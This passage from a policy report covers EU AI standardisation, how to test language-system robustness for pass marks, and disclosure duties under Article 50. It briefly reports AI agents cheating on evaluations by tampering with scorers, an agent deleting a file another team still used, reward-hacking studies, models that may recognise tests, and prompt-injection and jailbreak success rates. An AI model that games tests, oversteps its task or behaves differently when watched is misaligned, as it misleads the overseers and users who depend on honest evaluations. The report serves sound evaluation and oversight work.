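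The European Commission has given two accounts of the committee's membership. In its reply to the campaigners that month, it acknowledged that most participants came from industry and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards (European Commission, 2025). In February 2026, it cited a questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

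Both statements could be accurate. The membership may have changed, or industry experts may have been less likely to answer the questionnaire. Some "independents" could also be consultants with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. Outsiders cannot check, because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

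Counting members would not measure influence anyway. Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted thought civil society faced prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time it takes, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. The institute also doubts that the Act or its standards will answer the hard political questions, such as how much unfairness to accept.

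The Commission has made some efforts to correct the imbalance. On average it gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, though these grants cover all their work on standards. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group. An association of small businesses chairs the group that wrote EN 18286, the quality management standard. These positions carry influence, but a large technology company can easily afford to send more people to more meetings.

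### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the public to know who the experts worked for and to be able to read the committee's minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September with a letter asking the Commission to answer the complaint in writing.

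CEN and CENELEC restrict the sharing of information about their work. Their working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on a standard, and their code of conduct asks participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The committee's newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), refers readers to their national standards body for details of current projects because those details are confidential.

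Public access to finished standards is a separate problem, because standards bodies earn money by selling them. The 2024 court ruling made harmonised standards free to read because there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them as part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. It believes it must refuse requests for preparatory documents, because a draft has no legal effect and publishing these documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone can still comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has already made many of its choices.

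The Commission also described how it supervises the work. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation.

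These answers did not fully satisfy the European Ombudsman. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

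The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed their standards and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in designing any measure that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added several suggestions.

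The decision supports both the Commission's claim that it properly supervises the content of the standards and the campaigners' claim that the process is too closed. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

Some academics want a larger change. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their "twin track" proposal, in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws. The academics think the current process works well for product compatibility and basic health and safety. The Commission has meanwhile proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

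Most people have never heard of JTC 21, so its membership probably has little direct effect on public trust today, but it could matter a great deal after a scandal. If a certified grading system turned out to mark down poorer students, journalists would ask who wrote the standard, and it would be a poor answer to say that the experts' employers cannot be named.

### A seal from an unknown body

If trust follows authority, a seal from an unknown or distrusted body should do little for public trust, however demanding its test. Tan and colleagues expect trust to grow as tested products do less harm, and supporters of voluntary standards expect companies to earn it through their own reputations. Both views give less weight to whether the public knows and trusts the certifier.

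The new American state schemes might make products safer, but they look weak by this measure. Few consumers are likely to know any of Connecticut's verification organisations, and California's compulsory disclaimer means its scheme lacks the official backing that Knowles and Richards think people need.

The position also predicts that news of a regulator withdrawing a harmful system can increase trust in AI, because it shows that someone is in control. A simpler theory would predict less trust, because people would be hearing about another failure. Both effects could occur at once, and the result might depend on whether people learn of the harm and the withdrawal together or months apart.

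Researchers can run experiments that vary who issues a seal while keeping the product and wording the same. They need to measure how much participants trust each issuer before showing them the seal. Otherwise, a supporter of this position could explain any result afterwards by saying that a seal that worked must have come from a trusted body.

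## Whether robustness can be measured well enough for a pass mark

A seal can only be as informative as the test behind it. Supporters of tested minimum standards assume that a regulator can give a system a robustness score, get nearly the same score when the test is repeated, and use the score to predict the system's failures with real users. Regulators can already do this for some language systems but not others, depending largely on how many tests they run and where the test sentences come from.

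### How many tests are enough

Suppose an AI medical scribe records the wrong drug in a share p of consultations. If the tests are independent of each other, its chance of passing n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. After n clean results, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that remains possible is the solution of:

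(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 wrong drugs in a million consultations. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, a regulator would need 3 million tests without a failure.

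Ontario's purchasing agency tested scribes on two recordings. The 3/n shortcut does not work for so few tests, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 78 per cent on the failure rate, so a scribe that produced two perfect notes might still fail in three-quarters of real consultations.

A rule that allows no mistakes also rejects many good systems. A scribe that errs once in 10,000 consultations has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 tests. The regulator could permit one mistake, but would then need about 4,700 tests to support the same limit of 0.1 per cent.

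Retakes cause the opposite problem. A scribe with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If its maker can try ten times with fresh tests, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40 per cent. A standard therefore has to limit retakes or count all the results together.

AI researchers often leave out this kind of calculation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

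### Whether the tests resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use. Three thousand recordings from quiet clinics cannot show how well a scribe performs in a noisy emergency department. If the regulator applied the 0.1 per cent limit separately to each of ten accents, it would need 3,000 tests without a failure for each accent, or 30,000 in all.

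Tests on similar material also provide less evidence than the same number of tests on varied material. Five rewrites of one history essay, for example, share the same facts and argument, so a grader that handles one will probably handle the rest.

Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 17 per cent included any questions chosen at random from a defined range. They give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam does not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

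The obvious remedy is to sample real conversations from consenting users, but a new product has no conversations to sample. Its maker could run a limited trial first, though that would expose some users to an unapproved system.

### How hard to search for the worst case

A worst-case test keeps the lowest score among the variants a program tries, so the result depends heavily on how many it tries. Suppose an essay grader has a 2 per cent chance of failing on any one variant, and the failures are independent. If the program tries 50 variants of an essay, the chance that the grader fails on at least one is:

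1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent

The table shows the worst-case score of this one grader, whose average score is always 98 per cent, at different levels of effort.

| Variants tried per essay | Worst-case score | Relative drop from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 17% |
| 50 | 36% | 63% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% |

If the imaginary ministry in Singapore permits a drop of 10 per cent, the grader passes with five variants and fails with ten. A standard must therefore specify the search budget (the number of variants a tester may try) and the program that generates them. It should also state whether the program may use earlier results to choose its next attempt, since a search that does so will usually find failures sooner than a random one.

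Real failures tend to cluster. A grader that mishandles one verb ending may fail on many variants of one essay and on none of another. The worst-case score then falls more slowly than in the table, but it still falls as the search continues.

The search is hard to avoid because people cannot easily guess which wordings will cause trouble. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier study in which even strong open models did much worse on the worst wording of a request, and that wording was often unpredictable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wording for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

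Security testers already deal with search budgets. The startup Gray Swan tests whether outsiders can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that the chance of at least one of 15 different attacks succeeding was 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the attacks on the Nvidia model were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have only about a 17 per cent chance. A certificate could accurately report either the 15-attack figure or the single-attack figure, but buyers would draw very different conclusions from them.

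The startup also pays members of the public to try to break models' safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of safety tests, counts 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of those attempts succeeded. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3 per cent of attempts on the hardest model to break succeeded. Even at that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

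### What mathematical guarantees cover

Two methods can prove, for some text systems, that no permitted variant would change the system's answer. Such a proof could replace the search.

The first method is to calculate interval bounds. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The tester works out the range of numbers that covers a word and all its permitted substitutes, then calculates the lowest and highest values that could result at each later stage of the model. Suppose a simple filter labels a post harmless if 2a − b is positive. If a ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so the filter will label every permitted version of the post harmless.

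This method is efficient because one calculation covers every permitted version of a text. A 20-word post with five permitted substitutes for each word has 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. But the ranges of values that the method tracks usually widen at every stage of a large model, because the calculation allows for combinations of values that could never occur together. By the end, the ranges may be so wide that the tester can't reach a conclusion, even if the system is stable.

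Randomised smoothing takes a vote among many altered copies of the input. In one version, the system sees only k randomly chosen words of an L-word post in each copy. An attacker who replaces one word can affect only the copies that include that word, which are a share k/L of the total. If a share v of the copies vote for one of two labels, the label cannot change as long as:

v − k/L > 1/2

If a post has 20 words and each copy shows five of them, any given word is visible in 25 per cent of the copies (k/L). If the system classifies 80 per cent of the copies as "harmless", it will still classify at least 55 per cent that way after any one word is changed. Changing two words could alter up to 45 per cent of the copies, so a "harmless" majority is no longer guaranteed. The tester estimates the 80 per cent from a sample of copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. The system also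 has to classify posts from a quarter of their words, which is likely to make it less accurate.

Both methods work best for short texts with a few possible labels. They guarantee that the answer stays the same, but that answer may have been wrong to begin with, and some changes to the text should change it. A history grader that gives the same mark whether a student writes that prices "rose" or "fell" is stable, but it fails to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Dialect is also a problem, because it can change the order and number of words as well as the choice of words.

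Open-ended dialogue is much harder. A chatbot can give many good replies to one question, so its words need not stay the same. A useful guarantee would be that every reply remained true and harmless, but nobody has defined either mathematically in a way that a program could check. Each reply also affects what the user writes next, so the ranges in an interval calculation would have to cover every conversation that might follow.

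### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published guidance on such proofs. The 2022 draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. It says that the methods can be hard to apply to large systems, and that the number of valid English sentences is infinite, though a tester can limit the length of each.

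The draft distinguishes stability from sensitivity. An output is stable if it stays the same when a change to the input is noise, and sensitive if it responds when the change is informative. An essay grader needs both. For example, the mark it gives a history essay should stay the same if only the grammar changes, but should respond to changes in the facts.

This guidance is Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a general overview that divides the methods into statistical tests, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials and expert judgement, and notes that testers combine them in practice. An organisation first states its robustness goals and chooses its metrics, then plans the tests, runs them, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system met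 the goals.

The series gives engineers a shared vocabulary and a sensible order of work, but the overview leaves each organisation to set its own goals and criteria. If a system misses those goals, the organisation goes back to an earlier step and may add or modify metrics. This is reasonable during development, but in a certification test it would let a company that failed change the metrics and try again. The overview also calls the robustness of neural networks "an open area of research". A regulator could borrow methods from the series but would have to get its pass marks elsewhere.

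### How much wording still matters

Early studies of language models found that trivial changes to a prompt could have large effects. In one case, scores differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent ways of formatting the same questions. If modern models no longer had this weakness, a pass mark for it would be unnecessary.

*Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tested newer models. It altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks without changing the right answers, then ran them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. The table shows the average number of percentage points that three of the models lost across six multiple-choice benchmarks from the most damaging change of each kind.

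| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before or after the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The larger models were generally steadier, but typing errors and similar changes still lowered their scores by several points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its usual performance may be better. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.4 points from the most damaging changes to words, only slightly less than the 2.8 points it lost without it.

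A single kind of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. A buyer who chose the top system on an ordinary benchmark might therefore have chosen a different one if the questions had contained typing errors.

Rewording in fluent English seems to matter less. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether models put a living creature ahead of an object, for instance when rain starts to fall on both a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour. An AI model reworded the prompts, and two judges checked the results. Four models' choices showed no statistically reliable change across 262 reworded prompts. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a program that rewords a question may also tidy it. People who write in a hurry or in a second language make their questions messier, so a standard should require tests for typing errors and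 dialect that are separate from tests for rewording.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 now have successors, which may be steadier. A regulator would have to rerun the tests to find out.

### Dialects and languages

In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the one Tan and colleagues imagined for Singapore. They took 400 items in standard Vietnamese, such as reading questions and social media posts with an emotion to identify. People from six dialect regions rewrote each item, producing 2,400 versions, and the researchers tested ten models on them.

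Average performance fell by 2.8 percentage points, but the drop was 6.2 points for the dialects spoken from Quang Binh to Hue. Performance rose slightly for Northern Vietnamese, which is close to the written standard. A pass mark based on the overall average would therefore hide the larger drop from the speakers it affects most.

The size of the loss also differed greatly between models. On the dialects of the Quang Binh to Hue region, Mistral 7B lost 9.5 points and GPT-4o lost about two. With only 400 items, a two-point loss may be partly due to chance. Most of the ten models were small or old, so the results do not show how the best current models handle Vietnamese.

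Writing the test items was difficult even for native speakers. Reviewers judged 58 per cent of the rewrites fully authentic and said 72 per cent fully kept the original meaning. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the rewrites rather than the models. The researchers also chose items likely to contain dialect words, which suits a stress test but probably exaggerates the loss in everyday use.

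Comparisons between languages have a similar problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared models on English and Spanish versions of multiple-choice tests. The scores differed partly because one version phrased the answers in a more familiar way. When the researchers gave each answer several phrasings and used the best one, the gap shrank by 1.5 to 2.5 points on one set of science questions. If a regulator allowed a two-point gap between languages, a poor translation of the test could determine whether a product passed.

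### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A regulator might adopt benchmarks that researchers already use instead of writing new tests. For that to work, two benchmarks for the same quality should rank models in much the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests, and dropped eight that gave unusable rankings.

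Model rankings on benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and other capabilities agreed fairly well. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they did with one another, so the two groups may not measure separate abilities. For several safety qualities, including bias and refusal, benchmarks of the same quality often agreed weakly or not at all. A company required to pass "a recognised bias benchmark" could therefore choose the one on which its model did best.

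One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, describes John and Maria, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In recent commercial releases, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported.

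Bias may consist of several different things, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, and two sound tests of different things need not agree. These results therefore do not mean that the safety benchmarks are badly made. It is safer for a standard to name a specific behaviour, such as the change in a mark when a student's name changes, than to use a broad label. The study did not include robustness, but that label is at least as broad as bias, since it covers typing errors, dialect, noise and deliberate attacks.

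### A test that separates good systems from bad ones

A minimum standard only has to identify products that are clearly too poor to sell, not rank every product precisely, so an imperfect test may be good enough. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

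*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios and five repetitions of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference that large, so almost any pass mark would separate the two models.

Models near the limit are much harder to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If the law allowed 5 per cent, the model would pass on its measured score but fail if the whole interval had to be below the limit. The standard must state which rule applies. The stricter rule protects the public better and gives makers a reason to pay for more tests, because a larger sample narrows the interval.

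Cheating by agents differs from failing to understand dialect, so the tracker does not prove that every kind of robustness can be measured equally well. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Answers with no single right output

Tan and colleagues' test needs a right answer for every variant. This works for an essay grader, which should give every variant of an essay the same mark, but not for a chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement, since many different explanations would be equally good.

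Testers could check only the parts of an answer that have to be right. For a medical note, a program could check whether the drug, dose and allergies match the recording. The draft of ISO/IEC 23282, the planned standard for evaluating language systems, would help testers apply such checks consistently. But a note can pass them and still mislead by leaving out the patient's suicidal thoughts.

Testers can also ask people to judge whole answers, which is slow, or use another AI model as the judge. Desai and colleagues found that when two benchmarks both used an AI judge, their rankings tended to agree even if they were supposed to measure different things. Both using an AI judge predicted agreement better than covering the same subject did. A model could therefore pass partly because its style scores well with the judge.

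An AI judge's mistakes also limit how strict a pass mark can be. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good answers, a perfect chatbot would appear to fail about 30 of 3,000 tests, and the regulator could not confirm a failure rate of 0.1 per cent without having people check the rejected answers. If the judge misses failures, the failure rate will look lower than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

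A test of understanding can also miss what a system writes. *DiaLLM* (2026) found that one stage of training hardly changed models' scores on English dialect benchmarks but visibly changed the text they produced. A model may understand several varieties of English and still answer them all in standard American English. Some users won't mind, but a regulator that wants people to be able to get answers in their own variety has to test what the model writes.

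### Models with no fixed task

Tan and colleagues left raw language models out of their proposal, but Connecticut's verifiers will have to find a way to score them. The same error by a general-purpose model could be trivial in a homework tutor but dangerous in a medical scribe.

A small design choice can even reverse which kind of error a model makes more often. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as content moderators that answered with one letter to flag a post and another to leave it unflagged. On one benchmark, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged 26 per cent of harmless items and missed 6 per cent of harmful ones. After the researchers swapped the two letters, it wrongly flagged 4 per cent and missed 46 per cent. Most other results did not reverse, and the model is small and old. Still, two companies could have built moderation tools with opposite weaknesses on this model, and testing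 the model alone would not have shown which weakness each tool had.

Tests of general-purpose models are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model often cheats or misreads a dialect, any company that builds on it should check its product for the same fault. A good result does not show that the finished product works, because the company may add instructions, documents and software that change the model's behaviour.

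A regulator could test a chatbot with no stated purpose on the uses its maker advertises. A chatbot promoted for homework would have to pass a homework test. This would leave out everything else people do with it, including uses the maker knows about but prefers not to advertise.

### Systems that change after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. Between 10 and 18 November 2026, OpenAI and Google released five of the models on Gray Swan's tracker, including three Gemini 4 models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released on 12 November, cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, released six days later, cheated in 8.0 per cent. If a certificate covered a product "built on Gemini 4", the product's maker could switch from Neon to Hydrogen and more than double the rate of cheating.

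The cost of retesting depends mostly on whether a program or a person marks the answers. A program can check 3,000 labels from a content filter very quickly. If a clinician needs ten minutes to compare each medical note with its recording, 3,000 notes take 500 hours, and few companies would pay for that with every update. A standard could require the full test after a major change and a smaller one after a minor change, but someone would have to define "major" for software whose behaviour can shift unexpectedly.

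Regulators could also forbid companies to change the certified version without notice. This would make the certificate more reliable but delay repairs. Monitoring after launch is also useful because real conversations soon outnumber any set of test questions, but it can only reveal failures that somebody notices, after they have already affected people.

### Tuning to the test

If a product must reach a pass mark before it can be sold, its maker has a strong reason to train it for that particular test. Models can also be trained on a test unintentionally, because published questions end up in their training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded benchmark questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, and average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest original score, lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o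 lost none. Indirect questions may be harder, but difficulty alone would not explain why GPT-4o did just as well on them.

AI agents can also exploit a test themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on agents built from six leading models. When the agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in a set of cybersecurity tests in Britain. These results concern agents with some freedom to choose their methods, and an essay grader that only returns a mark has fewer ways to cheat.

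Hidden test questions, which Tan and colleagues also wanted, are the usual remedy, and Gray Swan keeps its questions private. But they have weaknesses of their own:

- Many language systems run on their maker's computers, so the maker receives every hidden question during the first test. The regulator must then write new questions for the next one, or run the system on its own machines.
- A company that fails cannot easily challenge a faulty question it has never seen. An independent reviewer would need access to the questions.
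- A system may recognise that it is being tested even if the questions are new, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised an emissions test.

The regulator can reduce the last problem by mixing test questions into ordinary traffic and by comparing test results with a sample of real use. A large difference between the two would be a reason to investigate.

### What a regulator could test today

The table sorts examples of possible requirements by how well a regulator could test them with current methods. A requirement may move up as methods improve.

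| | Requirement | What makes it possible or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Testable now** | A phone line works in every language it offers | A few calls reveal a complete failure |
| | A content filter keeps its rates of false alarms and misses within set limits | Every item has a known label, so the regulator can calculate how many it needs |
| | Accuracy falls by no more than a set amount when questions contain typing errors | The right answers stay the same; the standard must fix the kinds of error and the search budget |
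| | An agent cheats in no more than a set share of scenarios | A set test can expose very poor systems, though results near the limit are uncertain |
| **Testable only for narrow tasks** | A history grader gives the same mark whatever dialect a student uses | Native speakers must write or check the variants for each dialect |
| | A scribe records drugs and doses correctly | A program can compare these details, but people must judge the rest of the note |
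| | No permitted change of words alters a short text's label | Proofs can cover lists of substitutes or a few changed words, but may be inconclusive for large models |
| **Not yet testable** | A general-purpose model is "robust" | It has no fixed task, and its faults may change with the product around it |
| | A chatbot gives equally good advice in every dialect | Neither people nor AI judges have a settled measure of good advice |
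| | A chatbot never gives dangerous advice in any conversation | A search can find failures but cannot rule them out, and no proof covers open dialogue |
| | A fatal error occurs less than once in 10 million uses | This would take 30 million clean tests that resemble real use |

The appliance-style minimum that Tan and colleagues proposed could begin with the requirements in the first group. Those requirements would catch some serious faults, such as a Spanish phone line that speaks English. Several of the failures that worry people most belong in the last group. For those, a regulator would have to rely on other safeguards, such as requiring a clinician to confirm the dose before it enters the patient's record.

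## What disclosure tells people and how it affects their trust

When a regulator cannot set a pass mark for a language system, it can still make the company disclose what it knows about the product. Lawmakers then have to decide who should learn what, because a student, a school and an accident investigator need different facts about the same essay grader. The table lists a suggested minimum rule for each audience.

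| Audience | What they need to know | What a minimum rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| A person using the system | They are dealing with a machine | A plain notice before the first exchange, a truthful answer whenever someone asks, and a way to reach a person |
| Anyone who sees or hears its output | A machine produced the content | A mark that software can detect, and a visible label where the content could mislead people |
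| A buyer, such as a school or clinic | How the company built and tested the system, and where it fails | Test results for each important dimension, a list of what the company has not tested, and notice of changes |
| A regulator or investigator | What the system did and how the company checked it | Logs, test plans, full results and incident reports, kept for a set period |

Disclosure to one audience does not replace disclosure to another. The Israeli officers who arrested a man in 2017 over a mistranslated greeting presumably knew that a program had translated it, so they would have learned nothing new from a label. They needed to know how often the program mistranslated colloquial Arabic, which is the kind of fact buyers should get.

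### Data statements, model cards and IEEE 7001

Researchers designed several documents for buyers and developers before chatbots became common. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the text or speech used to train a language system, including which varieties of the language it contains, who wrote or spoke it, and who labelled it. For the imaginary essay grader in Singapore, a data statement might show that every training essay came from a student who spoke English at home. A school where many students speak another language at home would then know to run its own test before relying on the grader.

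In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups and in different conditions. Other researchers proposed similar documents for datasets and for complete systems. According to *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy and colleagues, 2021), these proposals help practitioners inform each other, so that builders and decision makers learn about bias before it does harm.

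A model card with robustness results would need more than one accuracy figure. This example for the Singapore grader uses invented details.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Marking the content of secondary-school history essays, but not grammar exams |
| Version and test date | Version 4.1, tested 9 November 2026 |
| Grammatical variation | Average 90%, worst case 72% (100 essays, five variants of each) |
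| Misspelling | Average 94%, worst case 89% (100 essays, five variants of each) |
| Source of the variants | A program wrote them and two teachers checked them |
| Not tested | Essays by students with dyslexia; essays longer than 1,000 words |
| Updates | The company will publish a new card if it changes the underlying model |

A card that gave only the averages would hide the large drop for grammar. The entry on what the company has not tested also matters, because without it a buyer could mistake a missing result for a good one. Companies write their own cards, so a rule would have to specify which entries to include. Otherwise, a company could leave out the dimension on which its product did worst.

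The standard IEEE 7001 grades transparency separately for each audience. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor who worked on it, described the plan in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), with a care robot as his main example:

- The robot's user should be able to ask why it just did something and get an answer she can understand.
- Safety certifiers need technical details and verified test results.
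- Accident investigators need a log of what happened before and during an accident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield thought it should be illegal to operate such a system without one.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need enough information to give evidence afterwards.
- The wider public needs an accessible explanation, much like a documentary.

The plan was to define measurable levels of transparency for each audience, from a minimum to the highest achievable. In the finished standard, these levels run from 0 to 5. A regulator could use them to require that an AI medical scribe provide detailed logs to investigators but only a short explanation to patients. Winfield expected transparency to build users' trust, and researchers have since tested versions of that claim.

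### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory, including for systems that are not high-risk. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains four duties:

- Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as correcting spelling, are exempt.
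- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people into biometric categories must inform the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

Providers of generative systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The other duties had no grace period. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

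The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to tell people that a chatbot is AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", is usually enough. A provider cannot rely only on its terms and conditions, a tone at the start of a phone call, a vague word such as "assistant", or a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs". The Commission expects periodic reminders where people are vulnerable or easily misled, for instance in health advice and complaints handling. Providers must also ensure that a chatbot says it is AI when asked, and that an AI agent discloses whom it is acting for.

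This duty covers only systems that hold a two-way exchange with people. The guidelines exclude automatic translation and transcription tools, so Facebook's translation tool would not need a notice, and neither would a scribe that only transcribes. An essay grader that only returns a mark would probably fall outside the duty too. From December 2027, a separate article of the Act will require schools to tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

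Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose how well a system works. Article 13, on instructions for high-risk systems, and the draft transparency standard cover performance, but the information is meant for deployers.

A voluntary code of practice covers marking generated content and labelling deepfakes and public-interest text, but not the chatbot notice. Munch (2026) summarises the commitments in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers who sign agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer a tool for detecting AI-generated content, and to test both before releasing a system. Deployers who sign agree to place labels where people will notice them immediately.

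The code adds no duties to those in the Act, but companies that don't sign have to prove their own measures are adequate. The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, and some organisations signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section, but xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney are not on the list.

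### A specimen notice for a chatbot

The following notice illustrates what a minimum standard could require for a customer-service chatbot in Ireland. The company and results are invented.

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. It answers questions about bills and faults for Example Broadband. It sometimes makes mistakes, so we recommend checking any price it gives you against your bill. We tested this version on 2 November 2026. It answered 940 of 1,000 billing questions correctly. When we added typing errors to the same questions, it answered 880 correctly. We have not tested it in Irish. You can type "person" at any time to reach our staff. You can report a wrong answer by choosing "Report" below it, and see the full results by choosing "How we tested this".

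Article 50 requires only the information in the first sentence. A standard or another law would have to require the rest. Most customers will probably skip the figures, but the line about Irish gives some of them a practical reason to ask for a person. The figures can also help a journalist compare broadband companies, if every company has to run the same test.

### What companies disclose when no law requires it

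*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as its training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company reports incidents.

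Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, using an AI agent to help find documents, and checked everything it found by hand. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

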